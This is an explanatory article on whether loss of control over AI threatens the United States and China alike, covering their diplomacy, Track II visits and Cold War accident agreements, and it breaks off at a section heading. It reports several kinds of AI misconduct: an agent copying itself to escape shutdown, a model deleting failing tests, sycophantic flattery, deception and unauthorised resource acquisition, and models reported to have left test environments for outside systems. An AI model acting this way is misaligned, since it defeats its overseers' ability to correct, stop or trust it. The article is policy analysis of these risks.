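# Loss of control over AI as a danger shared by the United States and China

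## What the argument claims and where it is made

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. Some scientists, former officials and policy researchers argue that such a system would endanger both the United States and China, whichever of them had built it, and that the two governments therefore have a reason to cooperate on preventing loss of control even while they compete for the lead in AI. People who make this shared-threat argument often compare the danger to accidental nuclear war, which threatened both the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War and which each side wanted the other to avoid.

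American and Chinese presidents have talked about the risks of AI at several meetings since 2023, and in 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about those risks. People disagree about how far those talks concern loss of control. Some critics of the shared-threat argument think the two countries share only narrower dangers, such as terrorists getting hold of a powerful model. Others, mainly in the United States, doubt that a rival government would treat the danger as shared. Officials and researchers also use similar phrases for quite different things, which makes the dispute harder to follow.

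### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American policy researchers, took the argument to China in April 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they describe loss of control as the risk that AI will grow "too autonomous and too capable" for people to reliably supervise it and correct its mistakes. For example, a company might put an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, in charge of its servers. The agent could then copy itself to machines outside the company. If engineers shut down the original, the copies would keep running, and nobody would know how many there were.

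The system in that case need not be conscious, hostile, or smarter than people at everything. People could also lose control gradually, without any escape. An organisation might hand so many decisions to AI systems, at such speed, that its staff approve whatever the systems propose because they have no means of checking it.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. For example, a programmer asks a model to get some software to pass its tests, and the model deletes the tests that fail. If the programmer notices and restores them, the model was misaligned, but people were still in control of it. Misalignment can cause loss of control when people don't notice the mismatch or can't correct it. Other causes include careless delegation, which can lead to loss of control even when a model is trying to do roughly what its users want.

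Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Criminals who use a model to search a hospital's network for weaknesses, and then break in, are misusing it, and the model is doing exactly what they ask. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was talking about misuse in November 2026 when he warned of "dangerous" Chinese models in the hands of people carrying out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

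Some people see loss of control as a more promising subject for talks between enemies than cyberattacks, because no government gets what it wanted from an AI system that nobody controls. A cyberattack is launched by someone who wants it to succeed, and that may be a government. Two rival states can agree to keep attack tools away from terrorists, but it is much harder for them to agree not to use those tools on each other.

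In practice, misuse and loss of control can overlap. A hacker could deliberately release an agent that copies itself and then be unable to recall it. A country affected by an AI system may not be able to tell whether it faces misuse or loss of control. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026.

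A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, and most worries about loss of control concern frontier models or their successors. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. The administration uses the term much more loosely than researchers, who have long used "superintelligence" for something that far exceeds human ability. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House announced in September 2026 that Xi had agreed to use it too. Readers can usually take "SI" in an American document about China to mean AI in general.

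### The premises

The shared-threat argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The makers of advanced AI systems may lose control of one.
2. The resulting harm would cross borders.
3. The harm would not spare the country that built the system.
4. So the United States and China each have an interest in the other's systems staying under control.

The first premise is that loss of control would be bad enough, and is probable enough, for a government to spend effort on it, even if it is unlikely. People who think engineers will always be able to switch a model off can reject the argument at this premise, without considering the rest.

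If the harm crosses borders, a Chinese failure would hurt Americans too, so Washington has a reason to care how carefully Chinese laboratories work. That alone would not give the two countries a common interest, because the potential victim of any weapon would like its owner to show restraint, and the owner may not agree. The common interest depends on a further claim, that the builder would also suffer. If that is true, Beijing already has its own reasons to want Chinese systems under control, and an American who asks for caution is asking for something that China should want anyway.

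The claim that an uncontrolled AI system would harm both countries, whichever one lost control of it, also sets loss of control apart from most military dangers. If a government could release such a system and shelter its own territory from the effects, the system would be a weapon like any other, and the comparison with accidental nuclear war would fail. The comparison would also fail if the damage stayed inside the country that made the mistake, because a rival might then welcome the damage.

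The argument concludes that each country has an interest in the other's caution, but this does not commit either to slow its own work, share technology or trust the other. Someone could accept every premise and still favour competition, reasoning that if Chinese laboratories are careless and their failures would reach America, the United States should stay far ahead and build the defences first. Whether the common interest leads to cooperation also depends on what each side believes, what it can check and what it would have to give up.

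Kelly and colleagues go somewhat further than the four lines above. They argued in Shanghai and Beijing that AI presents "risks neither country can manage alone", which adds the claim that a country's own precautions are not enough to protect it. This is reasonable if harm does cross borders, since an accident in China could then harm even a perfectly careful United States. They also told their Chinese audiences that working together on such risks is not a concession. This answers an objection they would meet at home, where many see any agreement with Beijing as a favour to it.

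### What "human control" can mean

Since 2023, the US and Chinese governments have repeatedly used the phrase "human control", or something close to it, in what they publish about AI. The phrase can refer to control over a frontier model, to humans deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, or to human involvement in military action.

In the shared-threat argument, control over a frontier model means that people can see what the model is doing, correct it and shut it down. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi tied the phrase to guarding against the safety risks of AI, so he probably meant the technology as a whole, including frontier models. But the Chinese account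 does not define the phrase, which could cover an AI system in a missile base as well as one in a laboratory. Bessent was about as vague in a speech that month, quoted in part in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He mentioned this together with testing advanced models before their release, so he too probably had the models themselves in mind, at least in part.

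In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That rule is much more specific than the argument about loss of control, since it covers only who may give one order. A government can follow it without taking a view on whether frontier models might escape their developers' control.

Human involvement in military action applies to far more decisions, from a single drone strike to the opening of a war, but it requires less of the human. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed on it, at least for major operations. A person can be involved without making the decision. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target picked by software is involved in the strike but can hardly be said to have chosen it.

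An agreement on one of these does not cover the others. A country could keep its promise to have trained officers at every nuclear launch console and still lose control of an AI agent in a commercial laboratory with no connection to its armed forces. Or a defence ministry could use a model to run drones that select and hit targets without any human approving the strikes, even though its engineers control the model and can correct it or switch it off whenever they like.

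There is some overlap. A nuclear launch is clearly a major military action, and banning machines from ordering one would remove a particularly terrible way for an uncontrolled system to do damage. But the Lima statement records agreement about who may order a nuclear launch, so it does not prove that China and the United States both fear losing control of AI.

### Official talks, Track II and readouts

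Official talks, which diplomats call Track I, are talks between governments, whose representatives speak for their states and can make commitments. They include meetings between the leaders themselves and the dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to start in May 2026. Official talks can produce confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. One example is the channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what would count as an incident when the White House announced the channel. It might therefore end up being used for loss of control, for cyberattacks, or for both.

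Much of the detailed case for treating loss of control as a shared threat comes from Track II dialogues, and from the conferences and private conversations around them. These dialogues are unofficial meetings between scholars, scientists or former officials. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and they often report back to officials.

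The April 2026 trip is a good example of looser unofficial contact. The travelers were Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served twice on the staff of the US National Security Council; Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; and Karson Elmgren, a researcher on China who once worked at OpenAI. They spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing and spoke at two conferences, the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and the China and Globalization Forum. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Elmgren explained technical methods for supervising AI systems too complex for people to follow unaided, and Kelly presented a way to spot early warning signs of loss of control that draws on intelligence work. They say some of the most substantive conversations took place in hallways, over meals and in side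 meetings, where they met officials, researchers and people from industry. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. However, they had gone to make a case, and they do not name the Chinese counterparts who encouraged them or report what those people said.

The public learns about official talks mostly through readouts, which are summaries that each government publishes itself. The other side does not have to approve them, so each government can emphasize what it liked and leave out the rest. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI in a long text that covers drugs, military contacts, Taiwan and many other subjects.

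The two sides' readouts often differ, sometimes on points of substance. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares what the two governments published after the May 2026 summit and finds that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. After the talks of 24 September 2026, the readout from China's foreign ministry included a remark by Trump that the two countries should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had posted online hours before the meeting that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that the White House had published no readout of its own by the next morning. Trump may well have said both things, but a phrase that appears in only one government's account is good evidence of what that government wanted on the record and weaker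 evidence of what the two sides agreed.

### Timeline

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi affirm the need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI.
- May 2024, Geneva: officials of the two governments hold talks on AI.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2024 to May 2026: the two governments hold no further formal dialogue on AI risks, a gap that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* counts from Geneva, so that the Lima statement falls inside it.
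- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- 24 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree on a Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel, which the White House announces the following night.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi calls for AI to remain under human control; Bessent says the next day that the two leaders also agreed on human involvement in major military actions.

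## The case that loss of control threatens both states alike

American and Chinese officials who accept that AI could escape human control may still ask why an accident in the other country should matter to them. People who believe the threat is shared answer partly by describing how the harm would spread from one country to the other. They also point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing to fight each other but still worked together to prevent a nuclear war that neither had chosen.

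### The arguments taken to Shanghai and Beijing

In April 2026, Kelly and colleagues took three arguments to China, one from each traveler. They describe the arguments as philosophical, technical and operational, and think the three together made a more complete case than any one alone.

Beall's philosophical appeal to restraint suits a mixed audience, since a Chinese listener doesn't have to accept American ideas about democracy to agree that people who hold a dangerous power should use it carefully. But hardly anyone opposes restraint in general, so an official can applaud the sentiment and keep the same policies.

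Elmgren said that frontier models now have trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that their size makes them increasingly hard for people to supervise by traditional means. According to *Global AI Governance*, the Shanghai Forum's summary of the panel (Cheng, 2026), he proposed "Using Barbarians to Govern Barbarians", a phrase from old Chinese statecraft for playing foreign powers off against each other. Elmgren used it for a set of technical methods in which AI systems would do some of the supervising: filtering training data, giving the model a moral education inspired by Confucianism, and monitoring it along the whole chain.

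The shared-threat argument is stronger because both countries face the same engineering problem. Supervising a model with trillions of parameters is as hard for a Chinese laboratory as for an American one, and a method that works in one country should work in the other. Elmgren warned that AI companies compete so intensely that they may be unable to do the right thing unless expert institutions govern them, which could be true of companies in either country.

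Kelly's operational argument used a method from intelligence work called indications and warning. An intelligence service that fears an invasion lists what an army would have to do first, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to the border, and then watches for those things. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from Kelly's employer, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies the method to AI. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deceiving people, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and sets out a scale of warning levels. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated cases in systems already in use. By level 4, such cases are widespread and have done measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have broken down and attempts to correct the system no longer work.

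A scale like this could help diplomats because it lets two governments compare what they have observed without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. IST argues that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. The figure is a threshold for taking the danger seriously, not an estimate of how likely it is.

The travelers' claim that common cause on such risks "is not a concession" is convincing for measures that require little sacrifice, such as warning each other of accidents. An American who helps a Shanghai laboratory avoid a failure that could damage American networks is protecting Americans, and the benefit to China is incidental. The claim is harder to defend for measures that require a larger sacrifice, such as an American company delaying a new model by six months. Whether that delay was worthwhile would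 depend on what Chinese companies did in the meantime.

### Why the builder would suffer too

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, worked to keep the United States ahead in AI, so his support for talks does not come from indifference about who wins. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argues that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. He thinks it would be deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the risks.

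His list of risks begins with terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make new biological weapons. He then lists military systems that start or escalate a conflict by accident, as armed forces leave themselves less and less time to decide, and trading systems that crash a financial market. He mentions a powerful misaligned system that threatens grievous harm to humanity only at the end, "looking further ahead". So the essay supports talks on AI risk in general much more than it supports the specific claim about loss of control, and most of its persuasive force comes from dangers that are nearer and easier to picture.

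The military and financial examples show how a system can hurt the country that built it. In both, the systems act faster than anyone can correct them. If an American bank's trading software sets off a crash, American investors are among the first to lose their savings. If a Chinese military system starts a war by mistake, China must fight that war.

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, is concerned with the most extreme dangers on Sullivan's list. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, accepts that alignment is difficult to define. He imagines a chatbot that is meant to make its users happier but learns to flatter them and tell them only what they want to hear. Some people would call it misaligned because it promotes the wrong kind of happiness, and others because the happiness will not last. But Wong says that a system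 that threatened human survival would be unacceptable on every account of alignment. China and the United States can therefore agree on the worst outcome even if they disagree about what a well-behaved AI system would be like.

That is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks cooperation must wait for shared values, but it does not show that the worst outcome is likely. Wong says that such systems "can and will happen" if people fail to ensure alignment, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. That figure is one eminent scientist's judgement, and other experts would put it far lower.

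Wong also wants a joint committee of officials and outside experts to keep an up-to-date list of warning signs and tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, and he wants universities in the two countries to work together more openly on the subject. He wants the two governments to track AI agents that malicious groups develop and spread. A fanatical group might threaten to release an agent that it could not fully control, and use the agent's unpredictability to extort money or concessions from governments, including those in Washington and Beijing.

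*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeals to self-preservation, whereas Wong appeals to humanity. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published the report shortly before the September talks between the two governments. The report argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other, as long as each understands how bad losing control would be. The Chinese Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, and a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. The party therefore has a selfish reason to keep AI under control, even if it cares nothing for Americans.

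The report also suggests that Beijing probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. This is a guess, and the report quotes no Chinese official to support it. If the guess is right, Chinese officials have good reason to ask how the United States supervises its laboratories.

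The think tank hoped the September talks would start a discussion about "pacing the frontier", or deliberately moderating the speed of the most advanced AI development so that methods of control can keep up. As first steps, it proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group, a declaration that research on alignment and control should be public, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

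By then it had become easier to believe that developers might lose control of a system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) both report that AI models went beyond their test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. A model that can break into another company over the internet could presumably do the same to a company in another country. But both developers tightened their safeguards and carried on, so these incidents fell far short of creating a system that nobody can ever shut down.

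Harm could also cross borders through trade. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who think a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did. Their example involves an attacker, but American shops would run out of the same goods if an uncontrolled AI system stopped those factories.

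The two countries might not suffer equally. A country that relied more on AI systems to run its economy would probably have more to lose, and one that kept its networks separate from the rest of the world might escape some of the damage. The argument holds even if the harm is quite unequal, because each government only has to expect enough harm to want to prevent it. It would fail if one side expected to end up stronger than its rival and thought that was worth the harm to itself.

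### What the Cold War rivals did about accidents

During the Cold War, a Soviet officer might have launched a missile without orders, or American radar operators might have mistaken something harmless for an attack. The side that believed it was under attack might then have fired back, and both countries could have been destroyed over a mistake. Neither government wanted this, and they took several steps to make it less likely.

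The first was the hotline between Washington and Moscow. It took a long time to arrive, according to the official American history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963). The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts met in Geneva in 1958 without a conclusive result. In 1962 both governments included better communications in their plans for general disarmament, but the Soviet Union would not separate that measure from the rest of its programme. That October, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries to the brink of nuclear war. In December, the United States suggested adopting measures against accidental war one at a time if necessary, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

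The hotline carried text. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) explains that leaders on a telephone would have needed rapid translation, while a written message gave them time to read carefully and think before replying. The cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government supplied the other with machines that printed its own alphabet. Washington paid for the cable between Washington and London, Moscow paid for the cable between Moscow and Helsinki, and they shared the cost of the rest.

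The hotline agreement did not limit or reveal any weapons, and the line proved useful for more than accidents. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Americans used it to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean, which Moscow might otherwise have taken as hostile. The two sides used the line almost two dozen times before the war ended.

The two governments dealt with accidents more directly in 1971. In the early sessions of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, their negotiations on limiting nuclear weapons, the delegations found that both were worried about accidental war, and they set up working groups on it. The result was the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which contains four main promises:

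- Each side will maintain and improve its own precautions against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary".
- Each will tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and so to war, and the side that owns the weapon will try to make it harmless.
- Each will tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if someone seems to be interfering with those systems, where this could create a risk of war.
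- Each will give notice of planned missile launches that go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.

Under the agreement, which has no expiry date, the two governments send urgent messages through the hotline. It doesn't provide for inspections. Each government judges whether its own precautions are good enough, and the other has to trust that judgment. Washington and Moscow could accept such a loose arrangement because neither stood to gain by breaking the central promise. A government that failed to report a stray missile might provoke the retaliation it feared.

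Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons went further than talking, because it meant helping a rival with technology. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), who studies such transfers, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. The Americans reasoned that a Soviet missile launched by a rogue officer could destroy an American city, so a better lock on the missile made that city safer.

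Washington did not follow this reasoning everywhere. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which applies the history of PALs to AI, reports that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union but that cooperation with China and Pakistan ran into trouble, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American experts had already worked with their Soviet counterparts but had too little contact with those in China and Pakistan to build on. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall risk.

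This gives some encouragement to people who favour talks on AI, and RAND concludes that American and Chinese experts should get to know each other now so that they can cooperate more closely later if their governments want it. On that view, the visit by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren was worthwhile even if it produced no agreement. The history is less encouraging about China, because the United States managed to help the Soviet Union with its nuclear locks but did not manage the same with China. That failure deserves at least as much weight in judging how Beijing and Washington will handle a common danger.

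### How far the comparison holds

Accidental nuclear war endangered both sides because each had missiles ready to fire at the other. A missile launched by mistake would hit the rival first, and the country that launched it would suffer only if the rival fired back. Loss of control over AI would probably hurt the builder first, because the system starts out on the builder's own machines. It would harm the rival only if the system or its effects spread. A government therefore has a clearer reason to fear its own AI accident than its rival's. Proponents reply that computer networks and trade connect the two countries closely enough for the harm to spread. Cheng records that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Shanghai Forum that AI is part of global supply chains and national infrastructure, and that it is "not a zero-sum domain".

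The 1971 agreement also depends on the owner of a weapon still being able to make it harmless. A government that reports a nuclear accident promises to do this, and the other side can wait for it to act. A government that has lost control of an AI system may be unable to make such a promise. It might prefer to keep quiet, because a warning could alarm the other side as much as reassure it, and would reveal to an enemy that the government's own networks were in trouble. Yet the warning would be very useful to the country that received it, which could close off or defend its networks before the system arrived. Supporters of an incident channel between the two governments, like the one agreed in September 2026, can argue that it should exist before the first serious accident, because a frightened government is unlikely to create one during a crisis.

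Sullivan thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control has only some merit. He lists five differences, the first of which is verification. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but counting algorithms is much harder, and finding out everything an algorithm can do is even harder.

This objection mostly does not apply to the hotline and the accident agreement, since neither depended on counting anything. If Washington warned Beijing about a runaway model, Beijing could act on the warning without inspecting American data centres. The objection is much stronger against an agreement to slow AI development, because each side would want to know that the other had slowed down. Anthropic says that the world would benefit from coordinated pacing, but asks for a lawful, verifiable and effective mechanism, which nobody has yet built.

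Proponents answer that rivals can work on verification together. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the United States and the Soviet Union collaborated on satellite monitoring, on-site inspections and exchanges of missile data. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification mechanisms and shared protocols as suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on AI. This is a good reason to start the research, but until it succeeds, neither government can reliably check the other's promises about its most advanced models.

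Dual use, where one technology serves both civilian and military purposes, causes two separate problems. Sullivan is concerned with the models themselves. The line between a nuclear power station and a nuclear weapon is fairly clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience in policing it. But a single AI model can speed up medical research for one user and help another kill people, so a government can't easily remove the danger without losing the benefit.

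RAND is concerned with the methods for making models safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the higher-rated ones. A developer can use this to make a model polite and careful, or to make it loyal to the Communist Party. A test that measures how well a model can attack computer networks can also help someone train a model that attacks them better. Even research into what goes on inside models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be valuable to Chinese companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips. The problem that arose with Pakistan applies here too, since a government with safer AI may use it in more dangerous places, such as its armed forces.

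RAND would keep cooperation away from technical secrets and focus it on subjects such as incident reporting, risk management and agreed danger thresholds. The United States might also learn from China, whose regulations already require companies to report certain incidents. The Center for American Progress would go much further and have both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. It also thinks American laboratories might do well to publish some of their safety practices even if Chinese laboratories do not, because a Chinese model with better controls is less likely to cause a disaster that reaches the United States.

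The think tank defends this by arguing that stronger alignment and control methods are not a long-term competitive advantage. This is doubtful as a general rule. A PAL does not make a warhead more powerful, but training on human feedback does improve a model's performance, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* acknowledges. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers would probably discover most of these methods in time, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. It seems reasonable to publish methods that mainly help people monitor or shut down a model, and to be more careful with methods that also make the model more capable. However, researchers cannot always tell in advance which kind they have found.

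Private companies are another difference. In 1971 the two governments owned every weapon their agreement covered and could order their officers to report an accident. American frontier models belong to several competing companies. A president can promise to warn Beijing about a loss of control, but can keep the promise only if the company tells the government in time. Sullivan concludes that talks will have to involve more people than arms control did.

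Some AI developers seem willing to pace frontier AI development. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to do so, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration has shown it can restrain private developers when it wants to. The administration used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to accept a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

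The reply is only partly convincing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted a formal pause, and supporting a joint slowdown does not commit a company to slowing down alone. The government's restrictions also covered the release of models to customers, whereas the most serious incident at OpenAI mainly involved a research model that the company used only internally. A government that inspects models before release may not learn of an accident inside the laboratory until after it has happened.

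Arms control has mostly dealt with states that threaten each other. AI adds threats from terrorists and criminals, and from systems that do things nobody intended. Sullivan expects this to bring opportunities as well as difficulties. A Chinese official, for instance, can talk about runaway AI without admitting that China has hostile intentions. However, officials who discuss both terrorists and runaway systems may focus on terrorists, the more familiar threat, and postpone discussing loss of control.

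The last difference on Sullivan's list is uncertainty. Nuclear weapons might become somewhat larger or faster, but governments basically knew what they were dealing with. Experts still disagree about whether AI is a normal technology that will take decades to spread or superintelligence is only a few years away. Sullivan recommends preparing for the whole range of possibilities and starting now, since the rules for nuclear weapons also took years to devise.

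Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy, though the areas of strong agreement included matters far from loss of control, such as how much developers tell users about a system. They also note that both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that AI might do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Both governments have therefore accepted in writing that the danger is possible, and they can discuss it even if they disagree about how likely it is.

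No event has shown the danger of losing control of AI as clearly as Hiroshima showed that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. IST conceded in its February 2026 report on loss of control that hard evidence of AI's potential for it "does not yet exist", although researchers had already seen all seven kinds of warning behaviour. There may never be one unmistakable event. IST's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that people would probably lose control gradually at first, without the obvious alarms seen in films.

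Proponents can now cite the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI calls what happened with its models a "warning shot" for the world. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, considers it by far the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. She thinks Americans can influence China a great deal simply by being honest about what they see and how they are responding. The Center for American Progress, which quotes her, proposed that American officials begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident and let the Chinese side ask questions.

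The history of the hotline supports them up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, so a visible catastrophe was not enough to make the rivals cooperate on accidents. The Cuban missile crisis finally persuaded them, although no nuclear weapon exploded. A near miss can persuade governments, so perhaps they could cooperate on AI without a catastrophe first. But the crisis of 1962 frightened Washington and Moscow at the same time and over the same missiles. The incidents of 2026 happened to American companies, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American companies are careless without concluding that China is in the same danger.

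## The view that only narrower dangers are shared

A Chinese official who does not fear runaway AI may still want to stop a criminal gang from using an American model to rob Chinese banks. On the narrower view, a danger like that is enough for the two governments to start working together. They can work on problems that both already recognise without settling whether anyone will ever permanently lose control of an AI system.

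Some people hold this view because they think loss of control is unlikely. Others take it seriously but doubt that two governments with so little trust between them will make progress by starting with the most disputed danger. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts accepted that out-of-control AI threatens both countries in theory, but they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is and expected modest steps at most. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

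### Criminals and terrorists with powerful models

Misuse by non-state actors is probably the easiest danger for the two governments to discuss, since neither controls every hacker or terrorist group and either country could be the victim. It also became more pressing in 2026. By May, frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. The day before Trump and Xi held talks in Beijing, Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that these models were a good reason for the Trump administration to put AI on the agenda.

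Thieves can exploit any flaw that a bank has missed and therefore not repaired. Singer expected Chinese models to match the American ones soon, which would give attackers more sources of the same tool. A gang might steal a model from a company in San Francisco, or download one that a company in Shenzhen had released for free, and use it against banks in either country.

Bessent had already warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and had urged the financial sector to prepare. He was worried about who might get hold of a model, a concern that didn't depend on whether a model might one day act on its own. Since a treasury secretary is responsible for the stability of the banks, this concern probably also helps explain why he, rather than a diplomat or a scientist, led the American side of the talks.

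The two governments could help prevent misuse in several ways without giving up any power of their own. They could press their developers to guard models against theft, or warn each other when they learn that a terrorist group is trying to build a weapon with AI. But intelligence services sometimes employ criminal hackers, or leave them alone as long as they attack foreigners. If either government promised to act against hackers who misuse AI, officials in the other would wonder whether the promise covered hackers it employs or tolerates.

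Agreeing on the danger doesn't settle what to do about it. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. He treated misuse as a reason both to talk to China and to stay ahead of it.

### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose an American company uses an AI agent to order parts for its factories. The agent malfunctions and sends millions of requests to the booking system of a Chinese port, and the port's computers stop working. The staff see a flood of traffic from the United States in a week when the two governments are quarrelling over Taiwan, and it looks to them like a cyberattack. If China strikes back at American networks, the Americans will see an unprovoked attack.

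This is the danger that most concerns Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that people may no longer be able to tell an AI system's failure from a deliberate act. The failure could come from a technical error, biased data, a model's false statement or an unexpected interaction between two systems. Governments used to have some time to work out who was responsible for an attack, but AI systems act so quickly that officials may have to respond before they know.

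An official who regards runaway AI as science fiction can accept all of this, because computers fail every day. The system at fault may be quite stupid, and its owner may fix it within the hour. Most of the harm comes from what people do in the meantime. The two countries also share this danger more equally than the danger of losing control of a frontier model, which would probably hurt the builder first. If a mistake leads to a military clash, both countries are in it, whoever made the mistake.

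Xiao blames part of the problem on describing AI as a race. People who think they are in a race put speed first, become more secretive, and tend to see even the other side's precautions as moves against them. Xiao writes that with trust so low, calls for sweeping frameworks of cooperation "may be unrealistic", and recommends smaller steps. Experts could exchange methods of evaluating safety, and the governments could run exercises, together or in parallel, in which an AI system fails and somebody misreads the failure. The two sides could also compare the terms they use for risks and explore ways of communicating about incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them.

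The exercises may be the most valuable of these. Officials who had practised the port case would at least know whom to call and how long it takes to get an answer. Comparing terms would also help, because the two governments have used "human control" to mean several different things and do not agree on what to call AI.

Xiao wants the two countries to govern AI's risks separately from their competition over its capabilities, but admits that this is hard. Separating the two is fairly easy for accidents, because Washington can tell Beijing that a factory's ordering agent has gone wrong without revealing anything about the best American models. It is much harder for testing frontier models, where the problem of dual use arises again.

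### Comparing how each side tests models

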